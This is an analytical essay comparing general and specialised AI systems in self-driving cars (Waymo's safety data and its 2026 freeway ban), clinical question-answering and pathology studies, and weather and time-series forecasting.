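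Waymo compares its taxis with ordinary human drivers in the same areas, including drunk and distracted ones. It took the human crash rates from police records and weighted them toward the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It also raised the human injury rate, because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo's own researchers and others have published papers on the method in peer-reviewed journals, and the company publishes the data so that outsiders can repeat the calculation.

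Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for firm conclusions about deaths alone, and the comparison leaves out freeways. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The number of Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because the company put more cars on the road.

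This record is good evidence for N1, the claim that narrow AI can deliver large benefits. It is much weaker evidence for D1, because Waymo pools miles from many versions of its software and compares the results with those of human drivers, so we can't tell from the figures how much Gemini improved the cars' safety.

### The freeway restriction of November 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. It stopped in May 2026 because of problems with construction zones and started again in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On one day in May, seven of its cars had driven between cones into closed lanes where people were working, according to Waymo's recall filing, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*.

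Despite the fix, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The company then suspended freeway rides in all five of the areas that had them, including those in other states (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction zone incidents and that the cars hit nothing.

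The ban will last until Waymo satisfies the department that it has corrected the problem. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One was over closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo did not yet have a remedy, and the other was over intersections where a person is directing traffic.

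These failures are a problem for the view that general knowledge will let cars handle unusual scenes. Hwang and colleagues had shown EMMA steering around construction cones in 2024. Waymo's August 2026 post gives a police officer's hand signals as an example of what a vision-language model can interpret. Three months later, the company was recalling cars over failures involving cones and officers. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that, in the collision behind the second recall, the car had followed an officer's directions, but something then blocked the officer from view. The car seems to have interpreted the gesture correctly and made its error afterwards.

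Waymo's explanation of the earlier construction zone incidents also suggests that lack of knowledge wasn't the only problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety regulator, the company says that its cars failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Broad pretraining might help a car recognise a construction zone, but it is less obvious that it would teach the car how to weigh a row of cones against a truck in the next lane at 65 miles an hour.

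### What driving does for D1

Driving supports a modest version of D1, the claim that models with broad pretraining now beat task-specific systems. The general model is valuable, but it is one part of the system among several. Waymo had more driverless experience than almost anyone and still found it worthwhile to add a general model to both its driving software and its simulator. But EMMA needed a huge amount of driving data to beat Wayformer, and the fast part of the current system depends on sensors that Gemini was not trained to use.

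The step to D2 is harder to make. Waymo's engineers need a general model to develop the car, which would matter if governments restricted such models, but passengers don't need one to ride in it. The deployed software is highly autonomous but has no use outside driving.

### Will rare situations require general intelligence?

Someone who accepts all of this might still predict that it won't last. Nobody can list in advance everything that might turn up on a public road. A car that never needed help would have to make sense of floods, parades, fallen power lines and people behaving strangely, which may take something close to a human's general understanding. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, made a related point after the freeway ban, saying that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the roadway and yet often "can't understand context" (quoted in WFTV's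 *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026).

Many of the failures on record, however, involved fairly ordinary events. Every learner driver in the United States has to know the rule about stopped school buses, but Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called a September 2025 incident with a school bus an "edge case", according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars stopped for the bus, then set off again while its lights were still flashing. Most of the violations that regulators are now investigating happened after Waymo had installed a fix. The failures involving flooding were similar. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane and slowed down without stopping.

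These cases can support either side. The cars had noticed the bus or the water, so they did not lack unusual knowledge. But a person who has been told once to wait for a school bus can usually apply the rule on any street. Waymo's software could not do so reliably, which is some evidence that it lacks a general ability that people have.

A car can also detect that it can't handle a situation and do something safe, such as stop, turn round or request help. Waymo employs people who respond to queries from its cars in uncommon situations. The company can also restrict where and when the cars drive. According to NHTSA, its interim remedy for flooding was to tighten the weather limits on the service and update the maps. The freeway suspension is a larger restriction of the same kind.

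Such restrictions are expensive and inconvenient. Stopping is not a workable fallback in the middle of a freeway, and a fleet that shuts down in a power cut, as Waymo's did in San Francisco, can block a city's streets. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, noted that robotaxis need freeways to reach airports, which account for "a huge fraction of the value" the business could generate. Relying on remote helpers also undercuts part of the case for narrow AI, since they supply general intelligence whenever the car doesn't have enough. A general model running in a data centre might one day do that work, answering questions about a scene without controlling the vehicle.

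If Waymo instead had to put human-level understanding inside the car, the car would still have only a steering wheel, brakes and an address to reach. It would fall short of the general agent in D3, which pursues open-ended goals. But it would weaken N2, because the car's safety would depend on limits on its controls and goals, and no longer on limits on its understanding. The car would also be autonomous, general and highly competent, the combination Aguirre wants to postpone. Waymo's current design keeps these properties further apart. A general model supplies hints, a smaller driving model chooses the path, and a separate check follows.

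## Do general models beat specialised ones in medicine?

Doctors can now ask clinical questions of a general chatbot or one designed for clinicians, so general and specialist models compete more directly in medicine than in driving. Specialist products include OpenEvidence, which is free for verified clinicians in the United States, and UpToDate Expert AI, which costs an individual about $699 a year. Both rely heavily on *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches medical sources for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. This lets the doctor check the answer's sources, but it can make the answer worse if the search finds the wrong passages or the model uses them badly.

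The Marginal Revolution post that called a victory for general models unsurprising was about a study from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. OpenEvidence has demanded that the journal retract that study. A later study, which OpenEvidence helped to run, had the opposite result.

### The NYU Langone study

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reported a first version of the study, based on 1,000 questions. Half came from MedQA, a public set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The rest came from OpenAI's HealthBench, which requires written answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked these against a list of points that physicians had drawn up for each question.

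| System | Type | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | General | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | Medical | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Medical | 88.4% | 75.2% |

On MedQA, the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenEvidence could easily have been due to chance. The gap on HealthBench was much larger, mainly because the medical tools' answers were less complete, less clear and less responsive to context.

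*Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026 that replaced the older general models with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These newer models also beat the medical tools on both sets of questions. The most important addition, which the journal required, was to have clinicians judge some answers without knowing which system had written them. Vishwanath and colleagues took 100 questions that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's private version of GPT during their work. Twelve US physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and three of them rated each answer. The team also tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries in ordinary search results.

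The journal's *Peer Review File* for the study gives these results:

| System | Average score (1 to 4) | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

The medical tools did about as well as a free search feature. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the medical tools overall, but they often scored the same answer differently. Their agreement was only 0.10 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, though most disagreements were by a single point. The averages are therefore more reliable than the score for any one answer.

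The systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful advice or made things up. This is reassuring about the medical tools, but a test of 100 questions could easily miss a modest difference in rare errors.

OpenEvidence had its lowest score, 2.84, on clarity, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. The physicians' written comments only partly support this. When the team sorted the comments on low-scoring answers by type of error, OpenEvidence received 13 labels for disorganised writing and only four for factual errors. But it also received 15 for incomplete clinical content and 12 for leaving out information that mattered for safety, while the three general models combined received ten for such safety omissions. The comments were optional and the team chose the categories afterwards, so these counts are only a rough guide.

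### The dispute over the study

One of the journal's reviewers objected that the first version was circular because OpenAI had developed HealthBench, an OpenAI model marked the answers, and another OpenAI model came first. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single marker with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Those three were also the general models being tested, so the reviewer was still not satisfied. The final paper treats the physicians' ratings as its main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

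Another worry was contamination, since MedQA and HealthBench are public and the general models' training data may have included the questions and even the answers. Vishwanath and colleagues replied that the 100 questions from NYU Langone had never been public, and that the general models led on those too. This is a good answer, although the questions came from people who had chosen to ask GPT.

The reviewer also thought the testing conditions were unfair. Vishwanath and colleagues typed questions into the medical tools' websites but reached the general models through an API, a direct connection for software. Websites can add hidden instructions and limit answer length. The reviewer added that a format of one question and one written answer suits chatbots better than reference tools. Vishwanath and colleagues replied that the medical tools offered no API and that the real questions were closer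 to the tools' intended use. They also noted that some makers of clinical systems advertise their own exam-style scores. The real questions still did not test how well each system handles the follow-up questions a doctor might well ask.

The first version also compared the average score of three general models with that of two medical tools. The reviewer called these comparisons statistically fragile, and the difference on MedQA (94.1 percent to 89.0 percent) was not significant. Vishwanath and colleagues removed the comparisons, deleted a sentence suggesting that the distinction between clinical and general models might become artificial, and limited their claim about the value of scale to "particular tasks". The published conclusion is therefore mostly about the two medical tools.

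The companies' response was much angrier. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), OpenEvidence called for a retraction and a public apology, and its co-founder Daniel Nadler accused the researchers of "naked intellectual dishonesty" for using contaminated benchmarks. The company also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for an API to help them build a competing product and that the paper appeared after it refused. UpToDate objected that the study had a small sample, could not be reproduced and lacked a rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer. It was right that outsiders could not repeat the test, because the researchers had released their scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set.

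Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its relevant interests as the rules required. Both companies were defending products that the study had rated poorly. Oermann had disclosed in the first version that he consulted for Google, whose Gemini later got the highest score from the physicians, and that he held equity in three other companies.

Another reviewer's comment matters more for the displacement objection. The reviewer pointed out that OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are both language models at their core, and that the original title could make readers think language models had beaten a different technology. D1 is about task-specific systems, and the study did not include any. It compared general language models with language models that companies had adapted for medicine. The companies have not published how they built these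 models, so Vishwanath and colleagues could not say why the medical models lost. The study also provides no evidence about agents, because all the systems only answered questions.

### The opposite result, with OpenEvidence's own questions

A team led by Jean Feng, a statistician at the University of California, San Francisco, ran a larger comparison later in June 2026. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in a single week, and compared its answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each of 149 practising physicians judged pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty. The answers were formatted identically, with the tools' names removed.

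The physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 for accuracy in 45.0 percent of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7 percent, and rated the two about equal in the rest. They preferred OpenEvidence to Gemini in 40.6 percent of comparisons and to Claude in 38.1 percent. The study's main measure is a system's win rate minus its loss rate, averaged over its three rivals. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

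OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and quality of sources. Its biggest lead was 38.8 points, on quality of sources, but that figure is hard to interpret because the physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without their citations.

OpenEvidence collected the data and emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians, of whom only 1.2 percent completed it. About half of those had an OpenEvidence account, and the company's lead was smaller among the rest. According to Spichak, it also paid the physicians who took part. Feng, Patel and colleagues, who are not affiliated with OpenEvidence, fixed the analysis in advance, kept the systems' names hidden while carrying it out, and released the questions, answers and ratings. Outsiders can therefore check more of this study than of the NYU one.

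Each study took its real questions from people already using the kind of system that won in that study. This may explain part of the disagreement, because doctors may use different tools for different questions. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many doctors do the same, each study could be right about the questions it used.

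However, the choice of questions cannot fully explain the different results. Feng, Patel and colleagues also included 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence won on those too, by 14.1 points for accuracy, although it had the lowest HealthBench average in the first NYU study. Both the versions of the systems and the method of judging had changed by then. Specialist physicians now chose between two answers, whereas an AI model had previously checked each answer against a list.

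Physicians' preferences are also biased. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, which may have hurt GPT-5.5, because it wrote the shorter answer in 83.4 percent of its comparisons. In the NYU study, bias could have helped general models instead. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak that holistic ratings would favour general models because they are more fluent and conversational.

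### Tests of late-2026 models

Exam questions are now almost useless for ranking the leading models, because the newest ones answer nearly all of them correctly. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, OpenEvidence announced in September 2026 that its new model, Darwin, had answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7 percent, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1 percent, so about six questions separated the four models. A few months earlier, OpenEvidence had attacked the NYU study for relying on the same benchmark. Darwin also came first on three other benchmarks, but OpenEvidence ran these tests itself.

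Medical systems also did better than general models in a test from outside the company. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave 1,536 Chinese-language tasks to eight general models and two medical ones, OpenEvidence and Baichuan-M4. All ten correctly answered at least 311 of the 319 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines. They did much worse when they had to apply the guidelines to a patient.

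In the hardest tasks, each system received a complete laboratory report and had to identify the clinical problem itself. In one case, on fatty liver disease, a good answer had to pick out the relevant results, combine them into an index of liver scarring, apply the right threshold and recommend what to do next. Physicians had assigned points to each step, and an answer with a safety-critical error earned nothing. OpenEvidence came first with 0.447 of the available points, followed by Baichuan-M4 with 0.374 and the general model Kimi K3 with 0.345. When the question was stated clearly, Baichuan-M4 was far ahead with 0.658, but OpenEvidence fell to seventh, behind five general models.

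Across all the tasks, Baichuan-M4 scored 0.563, OpenEvidence 0.449 and Kimi K3 0.446. Part of Baichuan-M4's lead may come from citing its sources, since the marking scheme gave points for naming a supporting guideline, usually a Chinese one, even though the instructions did not call for this. On the laboratory reports, Baichuan-M4 was the best at matching a case to such evidence but the worst at spotting the relevant information and at recommending what to do. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the best recommendations. Zhao and colleagues warn that two medical systems are too few for a conclusion about medical systems in general.

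*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones on questions about HIV. The exception was MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, which often came second. The paper warns that these results do not show that medical fine-tuning fails, because the models also differed in size, age and overall ability.

The same problem affects every comparison between products. If a new general model beats a medical tool built from an older one, the result may reflect the age of the models more than the value of specialising. A fairer test would compare one model before and after medical training, much as Hwang and colleagues compared EMMA with and without Gemini's pretraining.

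### Medical images

Pathologists diagnose many diseases by examining thin slices of tissue. *DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans et al., 2026) tested PathChat+, a model designed for this work, against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 300 cases from six countries. The models received an overview of each slide and close-ups that a pathologist had selected, then answered up to six questions, such as which organ the tissue came from, whether it contained an abnormal growth, whether the growth was benign or malignant, and what disease it was. For comparison, 31 pathologists answered questions about some of the cases.

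PathChat+ did not differ significantly from expert pathologists on four of the six question types, compared with two for Gemini and one for GPT-5. Its clearest advantage over both was in naming the disease. GPT-5 called 33.5 percent of malignant growths benign, compared with 10.8 percent for PathChat+ and 8.9 percent for Gemini. But Gemini called more benign growths malignant than PathChat+ did, 19.6 percent compared with 16.1 percent.

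PathChat+ lost its lead on questions written for a particular case. All three models got between 74 and 78 percent of the multiple-choice questions right. On questions that needed a written answer, Gemini beat PathChat+ on most measures, largely because it did well on clinical matters such as treatment and prognosis. The specialised model seems to have been better at recognising what was on the slide, but the general model was at least as good at drawing clinical conclusions from it.

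Lems and colleagues scored the written answers automatically by their similarity to a pathologist's answer, which can penalise a correct answer for its wording or length. The general models they tested date from 2025 and have since had several successors. Faisal Mahmood, whose laboratory developed PathChat, co-authored the study.

PathChat's developers joined an image model trained on pathology slides to a language model that already had broad pretraining. They then trained the combination on pathology questions and answers, so PathChat is not a task-specific system in the sense D1 requires.

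Google made MedGemma in a similar way, starting from its general Gemma 3 models, so it comes closer to the before-and-after comparison. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, larger general models often did better overall, but MedGemma beat some much larger ones on medical images. The small version, with about four billion parameters, needed 500 times less computation than the most computationally demanding model tested. After its medical training, MedGemma was only slightly worse than Gemma 3 on non-medical tests.

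A hospital could also combine the two kinds of model. *GSCo* (2024) proposes giving the predictions of small specialist models to a generalist called MedDr, which makes the diagnosis. MedDr is a generalist only within medicine. On one set of questions about medical images, its answers shared more words with the correct answers than did those of InternVL, a general model for images and text (59.6 to 55.8 out of 100). This supports a broad medical model over a fully general one, although MedDr was tested without the specialist models.

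### Hospital records

Hospitals also want software that extracts facts from patients' notes or predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. General models have less of an advantage at these tasks. They are trained on a great deal of published medicine, but a hospital's records are private and full of local abbreviations and conventions.

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared ways of using language models on clinical notes. Fairly small specialist models (345 million parameters) did substantially better than larger general models given only instructions and a few examples in their prompts. This held even when the researchers had little labelled data for fine-tuning the specialist models. Pretraining on clinical text also allowed smaller models to match or beat much larger ones trained on general text. The general models of 2023 were far weaker than today's, so this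 result alone is limited evidence about current models.

However, Jiang and colleagues, from the same NYU laboratory as Vishwanath, reached a similar conclusion in their November 2025 paper, *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*. The best model in their tests was one they had trained on hospital records. Vishwanath and colleagues cite this paper as an opposing view in their reply to the reviewers. The laboratory published evidence for both sides within weeks, which makes it less likely that it simply prefers general models.

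Jiang and colleagues trained even this specialist model on hospital records mixed with a larger amount of internet text. Their result is good evidence that a hospital gains from training a model on its own data, but it does not show that the hospital could do without broad data.

### How broad were the winners?

| Task | Best performers | Training | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | General models in 2025; almost no difference by late 2026 | Broad | Chose an answer |
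| Doctors' own questions | General models in the NYU study; OpenEvidence in the study by Feng, Patel and colleagues | Broad for the general models; OpenEvidence is a language model adapted for medicine | Wrote an answer |
| Laboratory reports in Chinese | OpenEvidence, then Baichuan-M4 | Language models adapted for medicine | Wrote an interpretation |
| Diagnosis from tissue images | PathChat+ | Broad text, then pathology images and questions | Named the disease |
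| Prediction from hospital records | The NYU laboratory's hospital model | Hospital records and internet text | Gave a prediction |

Medicine therefore supports D1 only if "models with broad pretraining" includes the specialists. General models have not consistently beaten language models adapted for medicine, and they seem weaker on tasks that depend on unusual images or private records. But most of the specialists that beat them also had broad pretraining. None of the main comparisons included a strong system trained from the start for one medical task, so they cannot show how such a system would perform against general models or adapted ones.

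As in driving, this somewhat supports D2 for companies that build the tools, but not for people who use them. A general product may even be the worse choice for reading tissue slides.

These tests give almost no support to D3, because the systems only wrote answers or made predictions, and people decided what to do. Snow, one of OpenEvidence's newer models, has slightly more autonomy. It can spend five minutes on several rounds of searching before it writes a report, but it can only search and write, not order tests or change prescriptions.

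The evidence for N1 is also thinner than in driving, where Waymo can count crashes. Ghassemi told Spichak that researchers lack enough evidence to say that any of these systems, general or specialist, improves patient outcomes. Good answers may well lead to better care, but only if a doctor notices, trusts and acts on them.

MedGemma also raises a problem for N2. A hospital might choose it as a narrow tool and use it only to read scans, yet the model would keep nearly all of Gemma 3's ability in other fields. The hospital's software and rules would limit how it is used, but someone with a copy of the model could run it without those limits.

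## Do general models beat specialised ones in forecasting?

Forecasters use AI to predict at least three kinds of thing: the weather, series of numbers such as a shop's daily sales, and world events such as elections. A new model has to beat a different existing method in each case. Weather services run physics simulations on supercomputers. Companies usually predict sales or energy use by fitting a small statistical or machine-learning model to their own data. Predictions about world events have mostly come from people.

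### Weather

A traditional weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. A supercomputer then solves equations for how air, heat and moisture will move. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading system of this kind. It produces a single detailed forecast and an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting points that shows how uncertain the outcome is.

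Google DeepMind's GraphCast learns from records of past weather instead. Its training data is a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of several decades of weather that ECMWF made by combining observations with its own physics-based model. GraphCast treats the globe as a network of connected points. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes its method as iterative message passing, in which each point repeatedly exchanges information with the points it is linked to. The model then predicts the weather everywhere six hours later, and uses that prediction to forecast the next six hours. According to *MR-GNF* (2026), GraphCast achieves state-of-the-art accuracy and runs orders of magnitude faster than a full physics simulation.

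GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, estimates how uncertain its forecasts are. It is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plausible state of the weather over many small steps. According to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), GenCast takes the two most recent states, generates the state 12 hours later, and repeats this until it reaches 15 days. Each run starts with different noise and gives a different forecast, so many runs form an ensemble. The paper describes GenCast as the first machine-learning model to significantly outperform ECMWF's ensemble at high resolution.

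*GenCast* (2023) compares ECMWF's ensemble with a version of GenCast that started from a single reanalysis. Each target was one variable, such as temperature, at one height and one time ahead. GenCast's average forecast had a lower error on 96 percent of targets, and its ensemble as a whole scored better on 97 percent. The comparison was not perfectly even, because the researchers checked GenCast against the reanalysis and ECMWF's ensemble against ECMWF's own operational data.

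GraphCast and GenCast are task-specific systems, trained only to forecast weather. They outperformed the physics-based forecasts without any broad pretraining, so their success does not support D1.

### Aurora, a foundation model of the Earth system

Microsoft's Aurora further supports D1. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma et al., 2024) describes the model, which has 1.3 billion parameters and was pretrained on more than a million hours of data, including reanalyses, past forecasts and climate simulations. These datasets differ in resolution and variables, so an encoder converts them into a common three-dimensional format. A processor then moves that representation forward in time, and a decoder converts the result back into the desired variables. In pretraining, which took about two and a half weeks on 32 GPUs, Aurora learned to predict the state of the atmosphere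 six hours ahead.

Aurora's developers then fine-tuned it separately for several tasks. *MAUSAM* (2025), a comparison of AI models on the South Asian monsoon, calls Aurora a foundation model because, unlike other AI weather models, it can be adapted to related tasks such as forecasting air quality, ocean waves and hurricanes. These tasks all belong to one domain, and Aurora has never processed news reports or code.

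| Aurora's forecast | Compared with | Targets on which Aurora matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, 5 days | The simulation run by Europe's Copernicus service | 74% |
| Ocean waves, 10 days | ECMWF's wave model | 86% |
| Tropical cyclone tracks, 5 days | Official forecasts from seven agencies | 100% |
| Detailed weather, 10 days | The best physics-based models | 92% |

Aurora also beat both GraphCast and ECMWF's model on more than 91 percent of targets in a standard weather test. This result does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because Aurora differs from GraphCast in size and design as well as in data.

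The air pollution experiment separates these better, because Bodnar and colleagues also trained a model for the task from scratch and compared it with the fine-tuned one. Pretraining improved the forecast for every target, by 54 percent on average, much more than the 14 percent that Waymo's researchers gained on nuScenes by starting from Gemini. High-quality pollution data went back only to October 2017, and human emissions changed abruptly during the pandemic, so those data alone gave a model little to learn from. Wind also carries pollution, and Aurora had already been trained on a million hours of data from which it could learn how wind behaves.

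AI has replaced only part of the physics-based system. Aurora's pollution forecasts start from an analysis that the Copernicus system produces, and Bodnar and colleagues also used those analyses as the correct answers. The reanalyses and climate simulations in the training data come from physics-based models too. Extreme weather may be another weakness. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites a study that, according to its title, found that physics-based models outperform AI on record-breaking extremes. However, Bodnar and colleagues found that more varied training data helped Aurora with extreme values in particular.

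In an August 2026 survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues report that no agent built on a language model matches GraphCast, GenCast or Aurora at numerical weather prediction. Aurora's success therefore doesn't show that general models like Gemini can forecast the weather as well. Agents in this field help with tasks that follow the forecast, such as interpreting a warning or coordinating a response. *AFDBench* (2026) similarly tests how well language models use numbers from specialist models to write the discussions that accompany US National Weather Service forecasts.

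*Xaurora* (October 2026) builds on Aurora to generate ensemble forecasts, but does not claim to beat ECMWF's. The paper also mentions Aurora 1.5, for which Microsoft had not yet released forecasts or accuracy figures.

### Sales, traffic and energy use

A *time series* is a sequence of measurements taken over time, such as the number of cars passing a sensor each hour. Companies have long fitted a separate model to each series or group of series. Newer *time-series foundation models* can forecast new series without further training. Developers pretrain them on a huge number of series from different fields so that they can learn common patterns, such as daily cycles and steady growth.

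Amazon's Chronos uses a design from language models. It sorts numbers into a fixed set of bins and predicts the next bin much as a language model predicts the next token. Google's TimesFM, trained on more than 100 billion data points, instead groups neighbouring measurements into patches and keeps their numerical values. TiRex uses a different kind of network, which processes a series in order while updating an internal memory. These models are broad in that their data come from many domains, but the data are all numbers.

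To compare forecasts of series with different units, researchers often use the *mean absolute scaled error*, or MASE. It divides a model's average error by the average error of a very simple rule, which is to repeat the value from one season earlier:

MASE = [(1/H) Σₜ |yₜ − ŷₜ|] / [(1/(T − m)) Σᵢ |yᵢ − yᵢ₋ₘ|]

In the top half, yₜ is the true value, ŷₜ is the forecast, and H is the number of steps forecast. The bottom half applies the simple rule to the T past measurements, where m is the length of a season, such as 24 for hourly data with a daily cycle. A lower MASE is better. If a bakery's forecasts are wrong by 6 loaves a day on average, and assuming the same sales as a week earlier would have been wrong by 10, the MASE is 0.6.

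*Assessing the Operational Viability of Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Soni, Das and Guduguntla, 2026) used this measure to compare three foundation models with four task-specific ones. The foundation models had no extra training, while the task-specific models were trained on each dataset.

| Data | Best foundation model | Best task-specific model |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic (862 sensors) | TimesFM 2.0: 0.482 | XGBoost: 0.514 |
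| Mixed daily series (4,227) | Chronos: 1.212 | DLinear: 1.211 |
| Transformer oil temperature (7 series) | TimesFM 2.5: 1.046 | XGBoost: 0.573 |
| Exchange rates (8 currencies) | TimesFM 2.5: 2.167 | PatchTST: 2.460 |

XGBoost builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. It easily won the study's energy case, which was to forecast the oil temperature of electricity transformers. Soni and colleagues suggest it won because it had learned each sensor's usual level from about two years of history. When the temperature suddenly dropped, XGBoost predicted a return to normal, whereas TimesFM 2.0 treated the drop as a lasting change. TimesFM did better when the models had only 48 hours of history from a traffic sensor. XGBoost could not calculate its weekly features, but TimesFM still predicted the two daily rush hours.

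The exchange-rate result is less impressive than it looks. The models forecast up to 96 days ahead, but the denominator of the scoring formula measured changes over only seven days. A forecast of no change would score about 2.5 on a currency that moved at random, and TimesFM 2.5 did only slightly better.

The ranking also depends on how error is measured. Soni and colleagues reported two other error measures, and XGBoost scored best on both across all four datasets, including road traffic. The traffic and mixed series are also well-known public datasets that, as Soni and colleagues acknowledge, may have been in the foundation models' training data. So the study does not clearly show that foundation models win, even where the patterns they learned should transfer best.

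### Sending each series to a suitable model

Foundation models are also slow. In the same study, XGBoost made 9,300 forecasts a second on an ordinary processor, while TimesFM 2.5 made 3.5 on a graphics processor. Soni and colleagues therefore propose a *Complexity Router*, which chooses a model for each series. It measures how irregular the series is, how much it varies, how strongly it repeats, and whether it has a trend, then uses these properties to estimate whether a foundation model would be worth the extra computation.

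On the 5,089 traffic and mixed daily series, using a task-specific model for every series gave a MASE of 1.178, and using a foundation model for every series gave 0.989. The best compromise used foundation models for the 30 percent of series that most favoured them and task-specific models for the rest. This gave a MASE of 0.970 at 30 percent of the cost of using foundation models throughout.

The saving is more convincing than the gain in accuracy, which was about 2 percent. Soni and colleagues appear to have chosen the router's thresholds on the same series they used to report the result. The router's only task-specific options were PatchTST and DLinear, which did far worse than XGBoost on traffic. If XGBoost had been available, the router might have sent even fewer series to foundation models.

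Fine-tuning does not always fix a foundation model's poor forecasts of an unusual series. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, collected two years of daily electricity use from one home. They fine-tuned TimesFM, which has about 500 million parameters, and trained a small network with fewer than 50,000 parameters from scratch. The small network's average error was 4.28, compared with 4.49 for TimesFM. But the paper also reports an error of 3.78 for TiRex, another foundation model, without fine-tuning and with the same lengths of history and forecast. If the tests are comparable, the best foundation model beat the small network.

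By September 2026, systems that combine several pretrained models held some of the top places on GIFT-Eval, a large public ranking of forecasters. *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (Chen, Stoffregen and colleagues, 2026) reports that TimesFM-3 was 15th and Chronos-2 was 46th. Pretraining on many time series is clearly useful on average, but a company with one important series and plenty of history may still do better with its own small model.

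### Does a language model help to predict numbers?

Some researchers have put a model pretrained on text inside a numerical forecaster, hoping that the model's skill with sequences of words would transfer to sequences of numbers.

In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) removed the language model from three popular forecasters to test whether it helped. The forecasters, Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll, were built on GPT-2 or LLaMA, two early language models. The researchers trained three simpler versions of each in the same way as the original, one with no language model and two with a single simple layer in its place. Across 13 datasets and two measures of error, at least one simpler version beat Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. The simpler versions also needed up to a thousand times less computing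 time.

Another test kept the language model but replaced its pretrained parameters with random ones. The forecasts got no worse, so what GPT-2 and LLaMA had learned from text apparently didn't help with these tasks.

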